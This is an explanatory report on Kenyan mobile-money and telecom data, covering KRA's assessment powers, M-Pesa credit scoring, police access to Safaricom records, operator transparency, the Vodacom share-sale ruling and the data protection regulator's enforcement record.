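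The new section 29A in Parliament of Kenya's *The Finance Act, 2026* (2026) lets the Commissioner of the Kenya Revenue Authority (KRA) assess a person's income from a list of sources. Mobile money is not on the list, but the list includes records that KRA has audited under section 59 and information submitted under any written law. KRA can therefore base an assessment on an M-Pesa statement that it obtains by notice. The Act leaves the ban on bulk demands for customer data unchanged.

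Radio Generation's *MPs rein in KRA* reports that the committee also proposed a safeguard, which would have made the Commissioner disclose the sources and calculations behind an assessment and show that the information was reliable. *How MPs plotted to 'kill' KRA's enforcement powers* (Macharia, 2026) also describes a disclosure duty. Section 29A of the published Act contains no such duty. The Commissioner "may" ask the taxpayer for information at least 30 days before the assessment, and the taxpayer may object. By contrast, a separate section entitles a person accused of running a tax-avoidance scheme to written reasons within 30 days.

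Parliament set tighter limits elsewhere in the same Act. Cryptocurrency platforms must report only information that is necessary, relevant and proportionate, and the Commissioner must log each disclosure of that information to another country. A log of section 59 notices to mobile-money providers would be just as easy to keep.

### What KRA does with the data

The analytics that KRA now uses mainly compare what taxpayers declare with electronic invoices and with the certificates that employers and customers issue when they withhold tax. Macharia reports that KRA has recently begun filling in income tax returns from such data. From January 2027, the 2026 Act will require KRA to issue these pre-filled returns by the end of each January, and taxpayers will then have two months to confirm or amend them. The Act does not settle what happens if a taxpayer does neither.

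Mutunga, a magazine writer, lists other databases that KRA's enforcement unit has consulted, including bank statements, vehicle registrations, import records, and water and electricity bills. The unit doesn't need machine learning to see that someone who declares a small income but imports a car and has a power bill as large as a factory's is worth investigating.

The government already matches tax records automatically, and it has said it wants to go further. The Standard's *State seeks legal backing to spy on your M-Pesa, bank accounts* reports a plan to analyse bank and mobile-money transactions for possible tax discrepancies. The plan was a reason for changing the law, so it is evidence of intent. Automated analysis of everyone's mobile money has not gone beyond that plan, and none of these accounts describes a model already running on the M-Pesa ledger.

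A simple version of that analysis would add up the money a person receives, subtract what is clearly not income and treat the rest as sales. Suppose Wanjiru's M-Pesa account receives KSh 150,000 in a month:

| Money received | KSh | Income? |
|---|---|---|
| Salon customers | 60,000 | Yes |
| Payout from her savings group | 50,000 | No |
| Relatives' contributions to a funeral | 20,000 | No |
| Transfer from her own bank account | 15,000 | No |
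| Loan | 5,000 | No |

Her real sales are KSh 720,000 a year, below the KSh 1 million threshold for Kenya's 3% turnover tax. Software that counted every receipt as a sale would put them at KSh 1.8 million and bill her KSh 54,000. It could identify the loan and the bank transfer by their transaction types, but a savings-group payout sent from the treasurer's personal phone looks like any other payment. A tax expert quoted by allAfrica objected to wider access for this reason, naming savings groups (*chamas*) and community fundraising as likely sources of error.

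### From transaction history to loan limit

Lenders already use M-Pesa records to make automated decisions. M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that Safaricom launched in 2012 with the bank now called NCBA, offers short loans to people who may have no other credit history. Fuliza, an overdraft introduced in 2019, completes a payment when the customer's balance is too low and takes repayment from the next money the customer receives. The lenders do not publish their scoring formulas, but such scores generally work as follows.

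1. The customer accepts terms that allow the operator and the bank to use her records.
2. Software turns her history into measures such as how long she has been a customer, how much money comes in, how regularly it comes, how much airtime she buys and whether she repaid earlier loans.
3. A model built on past borrowers combines these measures into an estimated chance that she will default.
4. The lender refuses customers above a chosen level of risk and gives the others a limit, often starting low.
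5. Each repayment or default changes her score, and the limit rises or falls.

M-Shwari launched with a one-off fee of 7.5% on a 30-day loan, which helps explain step 4. A KSh 1,000 loan earns KSh 75 if the customer repays and loses KSh 1,000 if she repays nothing. Ignoring other costs, the lender breaks even when 75 ÷ 1,075, or about 7%, of borrowers default. If the model estimates Wanjiru's risk of default at 4%, she gets a loan, which the lender might cap at, say, a tenth of her usual monthly receipts. Step 2 counts money coming in, so her savings-group payout could raise her limit, but it could also cause KRA to overtax her.

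The state's Hustler Fund began in November 2022, paying 14-day loans of KSh 500 to KSh 50,000 into mobile wallets at 8% annual interest. A KSh 1,000 loan earns about KSh 3, so the fund breaks even only if no more than roughly 3 in 1,000 loans default. No scoring system could keep defaults that low among people who cannot get cheaper credit, so the fund is a subsidy. It is closer to Togo's aid programme than to M-Shwari because its scoring determines who receives public money.

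A refusal by the fund also differs in law from a refusal by a commercial lender, because Kenya's constitution gives people a right to fair administrative action and to written reasons when a public decision harms them. A commercial lender can keep its formula secret to stop customers gaming it, but that reason is weaker when citizens are competing for a public benefit. A state-held list of borrowers and defaulters could be useful to other agencies, including KRA. There is no public evidence of such sharing, and the fund could prevent much of the risk by receiving only a borrowing limit from the operator or partner bank, not the transactions behind it.

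### Payment records and protest

There is little evidence that Kenyan authorities have used mobile-money records against protesters. In Mokaya's case, the police obtained calls, texts and handset locations. Press accounts of the Law Society's petition over protesters' data do not specifically mention payments. In 2017, Privacy International's interviewees described police searches of mobile money, but mostly in connection with terrorism and serious crime. Police may also read M-Pesa messages on a seized phone without access to the operator's records.

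Kenyans sent money by phone to help people injured in the 2024 protests, and a single search of transaction records for a collector's number would list every donor with the date and amount. A donor list is more revealing than a contact list because sending money to a cause usually shows support for it. These records could therefore be used against Kenyan protesters, though this has not been proven in particular cases.

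After the 2020 #EndSARS protests against police brutality, Nigeria's central bank obtained a Federal High Court order freezing the bank accounts of 20 people and organisations associated with the protests, citing suspected terrorist financing. The court lifted the freeze in February 2021. A judge's involvement did not prevent the freeze because the account holders had no chance to respond before the order took effect.

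### The case for access and the objections

Employers deduct tax from wages before paying employees, but a trader paid by M-Pesa can underreport her income, leaving honest taxpayers to make up the difference. Revenue is also short. Macharia reports that by 29 May 2026, KRA had collected KSh 2.17 trillion of the KSh 2.6 trillion due by the end of June. Fighting crime is another strong argument for reading transactions. After the DusitD2 attack in 2019, investigators alleged that one man had run dozens of M-Pesa agent lines, registered with different identity documents, and withdrawn large sums for the attackers. Each line might have looked ordinary on its own, and someone would have to link them to see the pattern.

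The first objection is that people hand over these records to move money and may not expect them to be used for anything else. The law lets KRA use a bank's information only for tax, but a customer who never learns of a notice cannot complain that officers misused the information it produced. Telling customers about the notice once an audit has ended would make the limit enforceable.

KRA could act more proportionately by asking companies for the yearly total paid into each business till and reading individual payments only where that total far exceeds declared sales. Many traders take payments on personal numbers, so till totals would miss those payments. For those traders, KRA can use section 59 notices, which each cover one taxpayer. The Treasury would have a better argument for bulk access if it published an estimate of how much tax the notices miss.

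The objection about error is harder to answer. Tax evasion is common, so software that looks for it would be right far more often than software that looks for terrorists. Suppose KRA screens a million traders, 300,000 of whom under-declare. A system that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would produce 210,000 correct flags and 70,000 wrong ones. That 75% precision is good enough for choosing whom to audit but poor for sending bills automatically, and the law makes it dangerous to ignore a wrong bill.

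Under the *Tax Procedures Act*, in Kenya Law's official online text, a notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of the amount owed unless the taxpayer objects within 30 days and supplies the relevant documents. If she misses the deadline, KRA can order anyone holding her money to pay it over, which on an ordinary reading includes a mobile-money provider. A salon owner who objected would have to prove, possibly years later, that a payment from a neighbour was a funeral contribution, though KRA's supporters can reply that the courts correct mistakes. The committee's proposal would have made KRA explain its figures first, so its absence from the Act matters more than whether the Act mentions mobile money.

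### Hiding details from other people

Since March 2026 Safaricom has hidden phone numbers in M-Pesa messages. This protects customers from people on the other side of a payment, such as a shop assistant who might otherwise save a woman's number and call her. Someone reading the messages on a seized phone also learns less about whom its owner pays. The ledger must still record the full numbers to move the money, so the change does not limit what authorities can obtain with a tax notice or a warrant.

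Customers' data also leaks through agents, who copy names and ID numbers into a paper book and receive phone numbers by text. Sowon, Munyendo and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Agent-Facilitated Mobile Money Services*, designed a withdrawal process that avoids both. The customer proves her identity to the provider with her fingerprint or face, or with her voice on a basic phone. The provider then sends the same short-lived code to her and to the agent, who compares the two and hands over the cash. The agent still sees the customer and knows the amount withdrawn.

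The researchers tested paper mock-ups of the design with 32 users in Kenya and walked 15 agents through it. Both groups preferred it to the present system, though participants raised problems that need fixing before any launch. The design assumes that customers trust the provider more than the agent, and it gives the provider more data. For instance, when someone sends a friend to collect cash, today's informal arrangements may leave no record of the friend. The new design identifies both people to the provider, which protects better against fraud but would also give an investigator a link that the ledger now lacks.

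Abuya (2026), in *Kenya’s new payments bill could force banks to share customer data*, reports that a bill from the Central Bank would let the bank require payment providers to share customer data with licensed third parties. Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026) presents this as open finance, the idea that a customer's history should be available to competing firms. Wanjiru might get a cheaper loan from a lender that could see her M-Pesa receipts. KRA could also serve a notice on each firm that received them.

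## What operators disclose, and who owns them

Tax notices, police letters and magistrates' orders all go to the operator, so it could count them. Some phone companies publish such counts, usually once a year, in a *transparency report*. A good report would give the number of requests in each country, the number the company refused and the legal basis for the requests. Safaricom does not give its customers these figures.

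### The figures that exist

| Country and operator | Number of requests | Number refused | Legal basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Safaricom | None, according to campaigners in 2025 | None | A "lawful mandate" in its privacy statement, a court order in its press statements |
| South Africa, Vodacom | Subpoenas and interception orders for 2015–2018, released on request | Not included | Section 205 and RICA |
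| Tanzania, Vodacom | About 99,000 in 2013, in a Vodafone report | Not included | A legal annex on national law |

The Tanzanian figure comes from the first disclosure report by Vodafone, Vodacom's British parent. The 2014 report covered 29 countries. MTN, based in Johannesburg, has published group transparency reports since 2020, which include request counts for individual countries.

Readers would learn more about Safaricom from the number of police requests it refuses than from the number it receives. If a company receives thousands of requests and refuses none, either the police are very careful about what they request or the company's liaison office is very lax in reviewing it.

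Safaricom has described the legal basis for its disclosures in two ways. Its privacy statement allows disclosure in response to a demand with "the appropriate lawful mandate", which could include a written notice from the tax authority. In October 2024 the company said it shared data only when a court order required it. That statement leaves out suspicious-transaction reports, which the law requires without a court order. A breakdown of disclosures by legal basis would clear up the contradiction without identifying anyone.

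### Why some countries have no figures

Secrecy laws explain part of the gap. Vodafone's 2014 report gave no figures for South Africa because, it said, the country's interception law, RICA, forbids a company to reveal that it has received an order. On that reading, a yearly total would reveal that at least one order existed. But Vodacom later released its interception counts for 2015 to 2018, so either the company had changed its mind about the law or the law was never as strict as Vodafone thought.

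The legal obstacle in Kenya is vaguer. Vodacom (2025), replying to campaigners about Safaricom, wrote that its openness about helping law enforcement "is determined by local laws" that apply to every operator, but it named no Kenyan provision. Kenya does make it an offence to warn a customer about a suspicious-transaction report, and detectives have good reason to keep a live investigation secret. Neither reason obviously applies to publishing an annual total, which would not alert any suspect.

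Safaricom also appears to have resisted disclosure. In Access Now's open letter *Vodacom must launch an investigation into Safaricom*, six organisations alleged that the company had sued a journalist to block the release of information about its data sharing with police from June to October 2024. They called the suit a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic. Safaricom may have had legitimate grounds, such as protecting the people named in the records, but it could have addressed that concern by releasing only totals.

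### What a count would miss

Published totals help outsiders spot changes. A jump in requests in June 2024, when the protests began, would be worth explaining. Outsiders could also compare the totals with court records. If an operator reported 30,000 requests for call data in a year and magistrates had issued 20,000 orders, the other 10,000 requests would need an explanation.

Request totals understate how many people the police looked at, as South Africa's subpoenas showed, and they leave out access gained without a request. Vodafone acknowledged in 2014 that authorities in a small number of countries had their own direct connection to the network, which leaves the operator with no requests to count. Kenya may have the same arrangement, if Privacy International's sources were right. It is also unclear whether Safaricom would log each lookup by police officers posted inside the company as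 a request or treat it as internal work.

Employees can misuse the data as well. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Court Kills 'Rogue Employee' Defence In Landmark Data Breach Ruling* reports that a Safaricom manager of networks and M-Pesa systems designed an algorithm to mine subscriber data. The breach affected more than 11.5 million subscribers. The case is one of the clearest examples of automated analysis of Kenyan telecom records, and a transparency report about state requests would not have included it.

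### Safaricom's own account of its technology

Safaricom publishes many other figures. According to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026), its 2026 Sustainable Business Report covers AI adoption, M-Pesa's growth, network performance and carbon emissions. M-Pesa can now handle 6,000 transactions a second, up from 4,500. Its platform for outside developers gained tools for detecting fraud and verifying identity. Businesses had connected to the platform 89,780 times, up from 55,000 a year earlier.

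Safaricom charges nothing for transfers up to KSh 100 or payments to merchants up to KSh 200, and customers made 17.1 billion of these free transactions in the year, 36.8% of the total. The policy helps poor customers, but it also means that buying a cup of tea, which people used to do with coins, can now leave a record of the time, the amount and the till. Any model trained on these records, for lending, fraud detection or tax, would draw on more detailed data about daily life than it would have a few years ago.

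A company's account of its own AI does not show what police can use. Safaricom runs its fraud detection and customer service systems for its own purposes, while the allegations concern software that police officers in the liaison office use to run searches. Safaricom's most specific statements about that software are the denials that it and its lawyers issued in 2024 and 2025. To answer the allegations, Safaricom would need to say which records the software can access and whether the software ever suggests people whom no officer has named.

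Safaricom's general promises are harder to assess. *25 Years In, Safaricom Commits to Data Protection and Transparency* (Thitu, 2025) covers the launch of the previous year's report. In June 2026 the company's head of customer privacy spoke at a data conference in Nairobi about keeping customers' trust (TV47, *Safaricom pledges stronger customer data protection amid growing digital innovation*). The six organisations had already complained that Safaricom published its emissions and water use but nothing comparable on data protection or human rights.

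### The letter to Vodacom

The organisations sent their letter to Vodacom's chief executive, Shameel Joosub, on 27 June 2025, less than three weeks after Albert Ojwang died in police custody. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, signed with the Kenya Human Rights Commission, ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa, Paradigm Initiative, the Data Privacy and Governance Society of Kenya and The Institute for Social Accountability. They wanted Vodacom to support an independent assessment of:

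- the tools Neural Technologies supplied to Safaricom, including any automation or location tracking, and the rules for police access to them
- police access to subscriber data without a judge's oversight between June 2024 and June 2025
- the reasons given for emergency requests that bypassed normal procedure
- disclosures about people who were later abducted, tortured, detained or made to disappear

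They also called for an urgent review of Safaricom's policies on privacy and police assistance.

The letter overstates the evidence in places. It treats call records as live location data and the "Find my Friends" prototype as a tool police already had. But an investigator with access to Safaricom's logs could have corrected both points, and the questions were well chosen. The period the signatories picked includes the date of the police letter about David Mokaya.

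Vodacom answered on 4 July. Stephen Chege, its executive responsible for human rights, wrote that the company took the allegations very seriously and understood Safaricom's practices to be in line with international standards. He said Vodacom had received assurances that Safaricom had "no case to answer" on Ojwang. Chege promised continued engagement and asked the groups to help campaign for laws that would allow more openness. He did not take up the request for an independent assessment or mention Neural Technologies.

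Safaricom's reply was courteous, but it rested on the company's own assurances. Access Now responded that customers deserved more than verbal assurances and that distrust was already leading some to boycott Safaricom, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. No boycott is visible in Safaricom's customer total for Kenya. Techweez reports that the total rose 20.1% to 57.9 million in the company's latest financial year, though that figure may count some people more than once.

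Vodacom did not control Safaricom at the time. Its human rights policy covers companies in which it owns at least 50.1% or has management control, Chege wrote, and its effective stake in Safaricom was 35%. Its stake rose to 55% a year later.

### The sale of the state's shares

Before agreeing to sell part of its stake to Vodacom, the Kenyan state owned 35% of Safaricom. Vodafone Kenya, a holding company, owned 40%, of which Vodacom effectively held 35 points and Vodafone 5. Other investors held the remaining 25%. In December 2025 Vodacom agreed to buy 15% of Safaricom from the state and Vodafone's 5% for a combined $2.1 billion, which would leave the state with 20%. ITWeb Africa's *Kenyan court stalls Safaricom-Vodacom deal* reports that the state would also receive about $311 million up front in place of future dividends on its remaining shares.

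Parliament approved the sale in March 2026, but opponents had already gone to court. According to The Standard's *Court again, declines to stop Sh204b Safaricom sale to Vodacom*, they argued that the public had not had a proper say and that the price was too low, and they feared foreign influence over data systems and mobile money. In May, three High Court judges suspended the sale. Developing Telecoms' *Safaricom-Vodacom deal suspended by Kenyan High Court panel* reports that the judges saw significant constitutional questions about national security and "data sovereignty", meaning a country's control over data about its own people.

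The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 26 June. The High Court heard the main case on 29 June but had not ruled when the shares changed hands on 30 June, according to Vodacom's *Update on the Acquisition of a Further 20% Interest in Safaricom PLC* (2026).

On 15 September the same three judges declared the sale of the state's 15% void and ordered the shares returned. On national security, Capital FM reports, they held that the state had handed a foreign company a majority stake in critical national infrastructure, including M-Pesa, without a National Security Impact Assessment. This violated Article 238 of the constitution, which sets out the principles of national security. They also found:

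- too little meaningful public participation
- misrepresentation and concealment of information about the deal
- unlawful procurement of the state's lead adviser on the sale
- failure to treat the deal as a takeover, which would have triggered stricter disclosure rules
- a breach of the constitution's principles of fairness between and within generations

Capital FM's account of the judgment attributes the data sovereignty argument to the petitioners and lists no separate finding on it. The national security finding concerned a missing assessment, so the judges did not need to decide whether Vodacom's control endangered anyone's records. A shareholder has no automatic right to read customers' call logs, but a majority owner can usually choose the directors who set the company's access policies.

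The petitioners feared what a foreign owner might do with Kenyans' data, while the signatories of the 2025 letter feared what the Kenyan state was already doing with it. A security assessment by the state might examine the risk of foreign ownership thoroughly and ignore the state's own use of the data.

Vodacom and the government both said they would appeal. The Court of Appeal refused to suspend the judgment in the meantime (The Rio Times, *Kenya Court Keeps Safaricom Sale Ruling in Force*, 13 October 2026). Vodacom told reporters on 10 November that it expected a hearing within weeks and could go on to the Supreme Court (Mawson, *Vodacom's $1.6bn Safaricom stake heads to appeal*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 24 November (Diarra, *Vodafone Books US$3.3B Gain on Safaricom*, 2026).

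If the judgment stands, Vodacom's stake will fall to 40%, and Safaricom will again drop below the threshold in Vodacom's human rights policy. If Vodacom wins, it will lose its best excuse for refusing to commission the inquiry, but it could still refuse by saying that local law limits what it can publish.

### Does state ownership explain cooperation with police?

It seems natural to blame Safaricom's closeness to the police on the state's 35% stake. Operators with no such shareholder provide a rough check.

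| Operator | Stake held by the state concerned | Cooperation on record |
|---|---|---|
| Safaricom, Kenya | 35% until June 2026 | Gave police a student's records on the strength of a letter |
| Airtel, Kenya | None | Call records used in a murder trial |
| Tigo, Tanzania, in 2017 | None | Sent an opposition politician's live location to the regulator |
| MTN, Nigeria | No direct stake | Police showed reporters call records and said operators had supplied them |
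| Vodacom, South Africa | Indirect, through a state-owned manager of public pension funds | Answers about 20,000 subpoenas a year |

The worst case in the table involved a company with no state shareholder. Operators need the state for their licences and radio spectrum, so a government can pressure a company without owning any of it.

Safaricom fought the regulator in court over the device management system even though the state owned 35% of the company at the time. The treasury also earned dividends from Safaricom, so it stood to lose money if a privacy scandal drove customers away.

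The comparison is limited because the cases come from different countries and years, and nobody knows how many requests each company refused. Safaricom is prominent in the Kenyan evidence partly because it is so large. With about 70% of the country's SIM subscriptions, it would account for roughly 70% of improper disclosures even if every operator behaved identically. State ownership could still matter in ways the table doesn't show, for example by making executives reluctant to challenge a police request.

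The sale offers a better test because the state's holding fell from 35% to 20% on a known date, while the police and the criminal law stayed the same. If ownership explains informal cooperation, the share of police searches without a court order should have fallen after June 2026, though perhaps slowly, since officers and liaison staff may keep their old habits. Safaricom could test this by comparing its search logs with the orders on file for the months before and after the sale.

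## The enforcement record of data protection law

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 created a regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), that can audit a company's systems, demand documents and, with a warrant, enter its offices. It could therefore compare Safaricom's search logs with the court orders on file without the agreement of Safaricom or Vodacom. The ODPC has handled thousands of complaints about spam, debt collectors and photographs, but it does not appear to have used any of these powers to investigate police access to phone records.

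### What the Act requires of an operator

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) places most duties on the *data controller*, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Safaricom is the controller of its customers' records. A supplier that handles the records on Safaricom's instructions is a *data processor* and has fewer duties.

| Section | Duty | Effect on phone and payment records |
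|---|---|---|
| 18–19 | Register with the ODPC and describe the data, purposes and safeguards | The public can inspect the register |
| 25 | Collect data for specified purposes, take only what is necessary and avoid incompatible uses | Records kept for billing are not free for any other use |
| 29 | Tell people what the company collects and who will receive it | Customers should know which third parties get their data |
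| 39 | Delete or anonymise data that is no longer needed, unless a law requires keeping it | Limits how far back anyone can search |
| 41–42 | Build in safeguards and make sure staff follow them | Covers access controls and logs |
| 43 | Report a serious breach to the ODPC within 72 hours and tell the people affected | Applies to leaks by employees as well as hackers |
| 72 | Do not disclose data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collecting it, without lawful excuse | Improper disclosure is a crime |

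Section 30 gives the state broad power to process personal data without consent. A controller needs a person's consent unless the processing is necessary for one of several listed reasons, including "the performance of any task carried out by a public authority". Khamala (2024) concludes in *Digital surveillance and big data* that the Act gives the government absolute power to gather personal data unrelated to national security or suspected crime. That overstates the power, because the processing must still be necessary and meet the principles in section 25, but the wording does cover almost anything an agency does.

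The Act gives extra protection to *sensitive* data, such as data revealing someone's health, ethnicity, beliefs or property. Its list of sensitive data does not include calls, contacts or locations. A lawyer could argue that mast records showing a weekly visit to a mosque reveal a belief. The Commissioner could settle the question under section 47, which lets her add categories.

### Impact assessments and automated decisions

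Section 31 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks and explain the safeguards. The controller must submit the report sixty days before processing begins, and must consult the Commissioner if the assessment shows a high risk.

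Regulation 49 of Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* lists high-risk activities, including large-scale processing, large-scale use of data for a new purpose, combining datasets collected for different purposes, and using innovative technology. A working version of "Find my Friends", the co-movement prototype, would fit at least three of these descriptions.

Under regulation 52, if the ODPC does not respond to a controller's assessment within sixty days, the assessment counts as approved and the controller may go ahead. An overworked office can therefore approve a risky system without reading the assessment. Controllers don't have to publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether Safaricom ever assessed the system that police search.

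Section 35 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and laws that contain suitable safeguards. If software alone refuses Wanjiru, the salon owner, an overdraft, the lender will probably rely on the contract exception. It must still tell her in writing that a machine made the decision, and she can ask for a new one that is not solely automated.

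The right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing would rarely help a suspect. It does not cover most uses of analytics in policing, because a detective who picks a name from a ranked list of phones has formally made the decision himself, even if he only accepts the top result.

### The exemptions for security and public interest

Section 51 exempts processing that is necessary for national security or public interest, as well as disclosures required by a written law or a court order. Parliament has refused to add tax collection to these exemptions.

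The regulations make the security exemption very broad. Regulation 54 treats any processing by a national security organ "in furtherance of their mandate" as processing for national security. Article 239 of the constitution lists these organs as the defence forces, the intelligence service and the police, so on a literal reading, a police detective who processes data to find a stolen phone is doing so for national security. The same regulation requires anyone who wants the exemption to apply to the Cabinet Secretary, a government minister, for a certificate. It does not require the minister to consult the Commissioner or publish the certificate.

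Suppose a detective writes to an operator about a suspected offence, without a court order. The operator could look for cover in three places:

1. A written law that requires disclosure. A letter is not a court order, so the police would have to name a statute that compels an answer.
2. National security. On the stricter reading of regulation 54, the police would need the minister's certificate.
3. Public interest. Regulation 56 includes "taking appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity", which describes nearly every police request.

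The public-interest clause is the easiest for an operator to use, and it could make the court-order requirement look optional. A customer would have good grounds to object, because the Act exempts only what is *necessary* and a regulation cannot override the constitutional right to privacy.

Section 51 also requires the controller, even when an exemption applies, to process data lawfully, collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure it. If police want to know who owned a number on one afternoon, a subscriber's name may be enough, and a month of call and mast records is probably more than they need. The Commissioner could examine whether the data exceeded the minimum without first deciding whether the police were exempt.

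### What the ODPC has done with complaints

The most recent totals date from January 2026. Dawan Africa's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026) has the more complete set, and Capital Business' report of the same name (2026) has matching figures for complaints, compensation and settlements. The figures in the earlier column come from ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), the office's application for an international prize.

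| | By 31 May 2025 | By 26 January 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 7,611 | 9,061 | 1,450 |
| Determinations (formal decisions) | 247 | 357 | 110 |
| Enforcement notices | 112 | 134 | 22 |
| Penalty notices | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| Compensation orders | 134 | 184 | 50 |
| Settlements through mediation or negotiation | 52 | 84 | 32 |

Complaints are arriving faster. The office had received 6,592 by November 2024, according to Eastleigh Voice's *88 per cent of personal data violation complaints resolved*, so it received about 175 a month over the next fourteen months, up from fewer than 140 a month in its first four years.

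The ODPC said it had resolved 7,497 complaints by May 2025, but it had issued only 247 determinations and settled 52 cases, together about one complaint in 25. The other 7,200 or so must have ended some other way. The outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told Capital FM that her office first checks whether a complaint falls within its mandate, so it may have turned many away at that stage. In other cases, the company may have complied after the regulator wrote to it. A complaint about police access could also end at the mandate check, and the totals would not show it.

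The office now relies much more on compensation than on fines. It issued 50 compensation orders and one penalty notice in eight months. Olage (2026) reports that in 2025 the office ordered banks, credit firms, hotels, schools, marketing agencies and telecom companies to pay a total of more than KSh 30 million in compensation.

The ODPC's published totals do not break cases down by type of respondent. Individual decisions give a partial picture.

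| Respondent | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Phone makers | Oppo Kenya, penalty for putting a person's photograph on Instagram without consent | KSh 5 million |
| Schools | A school, penalty in September 2023 | KSh 4.5 million |
| Digital lenders | A digital credit provider, penalty in September 2023 | KSh 2.975 million |
| Operators | Liquid Telecom, compensation to one customer | KSh 700,000 |
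| Farms | Bohemian Flowers, compensation to 13 people | KSh 650,000 |
| State bodies | A guidance note for the public sector; no publicly known penalty | None |

The first three amounts are from the ODPC's award application, and the farm's is from DataHub (2026), a digest of Kenyan decisions. allAfrica reports that Liquid Telecom was still using a man's data a year after he asked the company to delete it.

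Digital lenders are the most frequent offenders. Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing* reports that a third of the 2024 determinations involved providers of digital financial services. *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report* (Ndungu, 2025) describes a bank customer who kept receiving the bank's messages after asking it to stop processing his data. In most of these cases, the victim could see the violation on a phone screen.

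The size of the fines is a problem in itself. Section 63 caps a penalty at KSh 5 million or one per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so the percentage applies only to businesses with a turnover below KSh 500 million. Safaricom, which takes in hundreds of billions of shillings a year, faces the same maximum as Oppo's Kenyan office.

### Police access and the complaints about Safaricom

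The public record shows no ODPC investigation, notice or penalty over police access to telecom data, and no outcome of any complaint about Safaricom's dealings with the police. In its petition over protesters' data, the Law Society accuses the ODPC of failing to act. The High Court has not yet ruled on that claim.

Section 9 lets the ODPC investigate on its own initiative, as it did with Worldcoin, a project that scanned Kenyans' irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. The ODPC ordered the company to stop. In May 2025, in a case brought by Katiba Institute and others, the High Court ordered the data deleted, and the ODPC later supervised the deletion.

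The ODPC's contact with the telecom industry has been gentler. In early 2026 it received what its bulletin calls a "courtesy call" from an association of network service providers (ODPC, 2026). They held introductory discussions on members' duties under the Act, which was by then more than six years old.

Section 57 of the Act would be especially useful here because it lets the Commissioner order anyone to produce records for an investigation of a complaint, unless another law prevents them from disclosing them. Safaricom might rely on that exception, but it would then have to name the law, which neither it nor Vodacom has done in public.

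Section 66 lets the Commissioner ask a court to preserve personal data, including traffic data, that is in danger of being lost. If Safaricom does delete call data after 90 days, a request in the first week after a disappearance could save the person's records while the family prepares its case. The family would still need a court order or the company's cooperation to see the records.

### Katiba Institute and the digital identity scheme

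Courts have dealt with the harder questions, usually after private citizens or campaigners sued. The first important ruling concerned Huduma Namba, a scheme to give every resident a single identity number linked to a biometric database. Officials collected the details of some 37 million people in 2019, before the Data Protection Act took effect. The government announced the rollout of identity cards on 18 November 2020, two days after Kassait became the first Data Commissioner.

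Katiba Institute argued that the state had never carried out an impact assessment. The government replied that the Act could not apply to data collected before it existed. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah sided with Katiba Institute. He reasoned that the Act gives effect to a right to privacy that the constitution had protected since 2010, so it covered data the state already held. He quashed the rollout and, as Khamala notes, directed the state to carry out the assessment.

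The ruling could also matter for phone records. Safaricom's arrangement with Neural Technologies began in 2012, and the company might argue that a system that old needs no assessment. Ngaah's reasoning weakens that argument. So does Regulation 49, which also requires an assessment for any change that may raise the risk to customers, such as adding a portal for officers in the field.

An impact assessment is a procedural safeguard, so the state can carry one out, conclude that its own scheme is proportionate and proceed. In the Huduma case, the court's order required officials to justify the scheme before continuing, which achieved more than any fine on a ministry would have.

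### The phone-number judgment

Erastus Ngura Odhiambo, a prisoner, challenged mobile operators' practice of reassigning unused numbers to new customers. People in prison cannot keep a SIM active, and whoever gets the number next may also get messages about the former owner's bank, mobile money and online accounts. On 19 March 2026 Justice Lawrence Mugambi of Kenya's High Court ruled that registered phone numbers are personal data under the constitutional right to privacy, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. He barred operators, including Safaricom, from automatically recycling dormant numbers without the original subscriber's consent.

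JURIST describes the numbers as *sensitive* personal data. The statutory definition of that term does not mention them, so it is safer to read the phrase as a description of how much a number can reveal than as a new legal category.

Recycled numbers can also mislead investigators. An analyst who searches several years of records under one number may combine the calls and payments of two people and treat the second owner as an associate of the first owner's friends. Operators fairly object, however, that numbers are finite and that a subscriber who has died cannot consent. The judge gave the Attorney General six months to write rules on notice, consent and technical safeguards, a period that ended on 19 September 2026.

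### Why the "rogue employee" defence failed

The award to 11 Safaricom customers is the most important of these rulings for companies. Someone had taken their betting histories and transaction records from Safaricom's internal systems and given them to outsiders. *Safaricom Ordered to Pay KES 9.9 Million Over Customer Data Breach* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye awarded each customer KSh 900,000 in May 2026.

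Safaricom argued that it was not responsible because a rogue employee had acted outside his authority. That argument has some force in ordinary employment law, where an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work but may not be liable for an employee's private scheme. Mwamuye instead held that Article 31 of the constitution, the right to privacy, places a *positive and non-delegable duty* on whoever controls personal data. The duty is positive because the company must take steps to protect the data as well as refrain from misusing it. It is non-delegable because the company remains responsible if the protection fails, even when it has given the work to an employee or a supplier.

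On this view, a dishonest employee is one of the dangers the company was supposed to guard against, so blaming him does not excuse the company. The judge found poor data governance, weak oversight and inadequate security controls, and held that these failures had made the breach possible. He also found violations of the rights to dignity and consumer protection.

Mwamuye relied on actual failures in Safaricom's systems, so a company that could show strict access limits, working alerts and a quick response might still win. Section 65 of the Act provides a similar defence for a controller that proves it was not responsible in any way for the event. Section 65 also already counted distress as damage, so the ruling's novelty is mainly in the constitutional duty, although Ngugi treats compensation without financial loss as a significant step.

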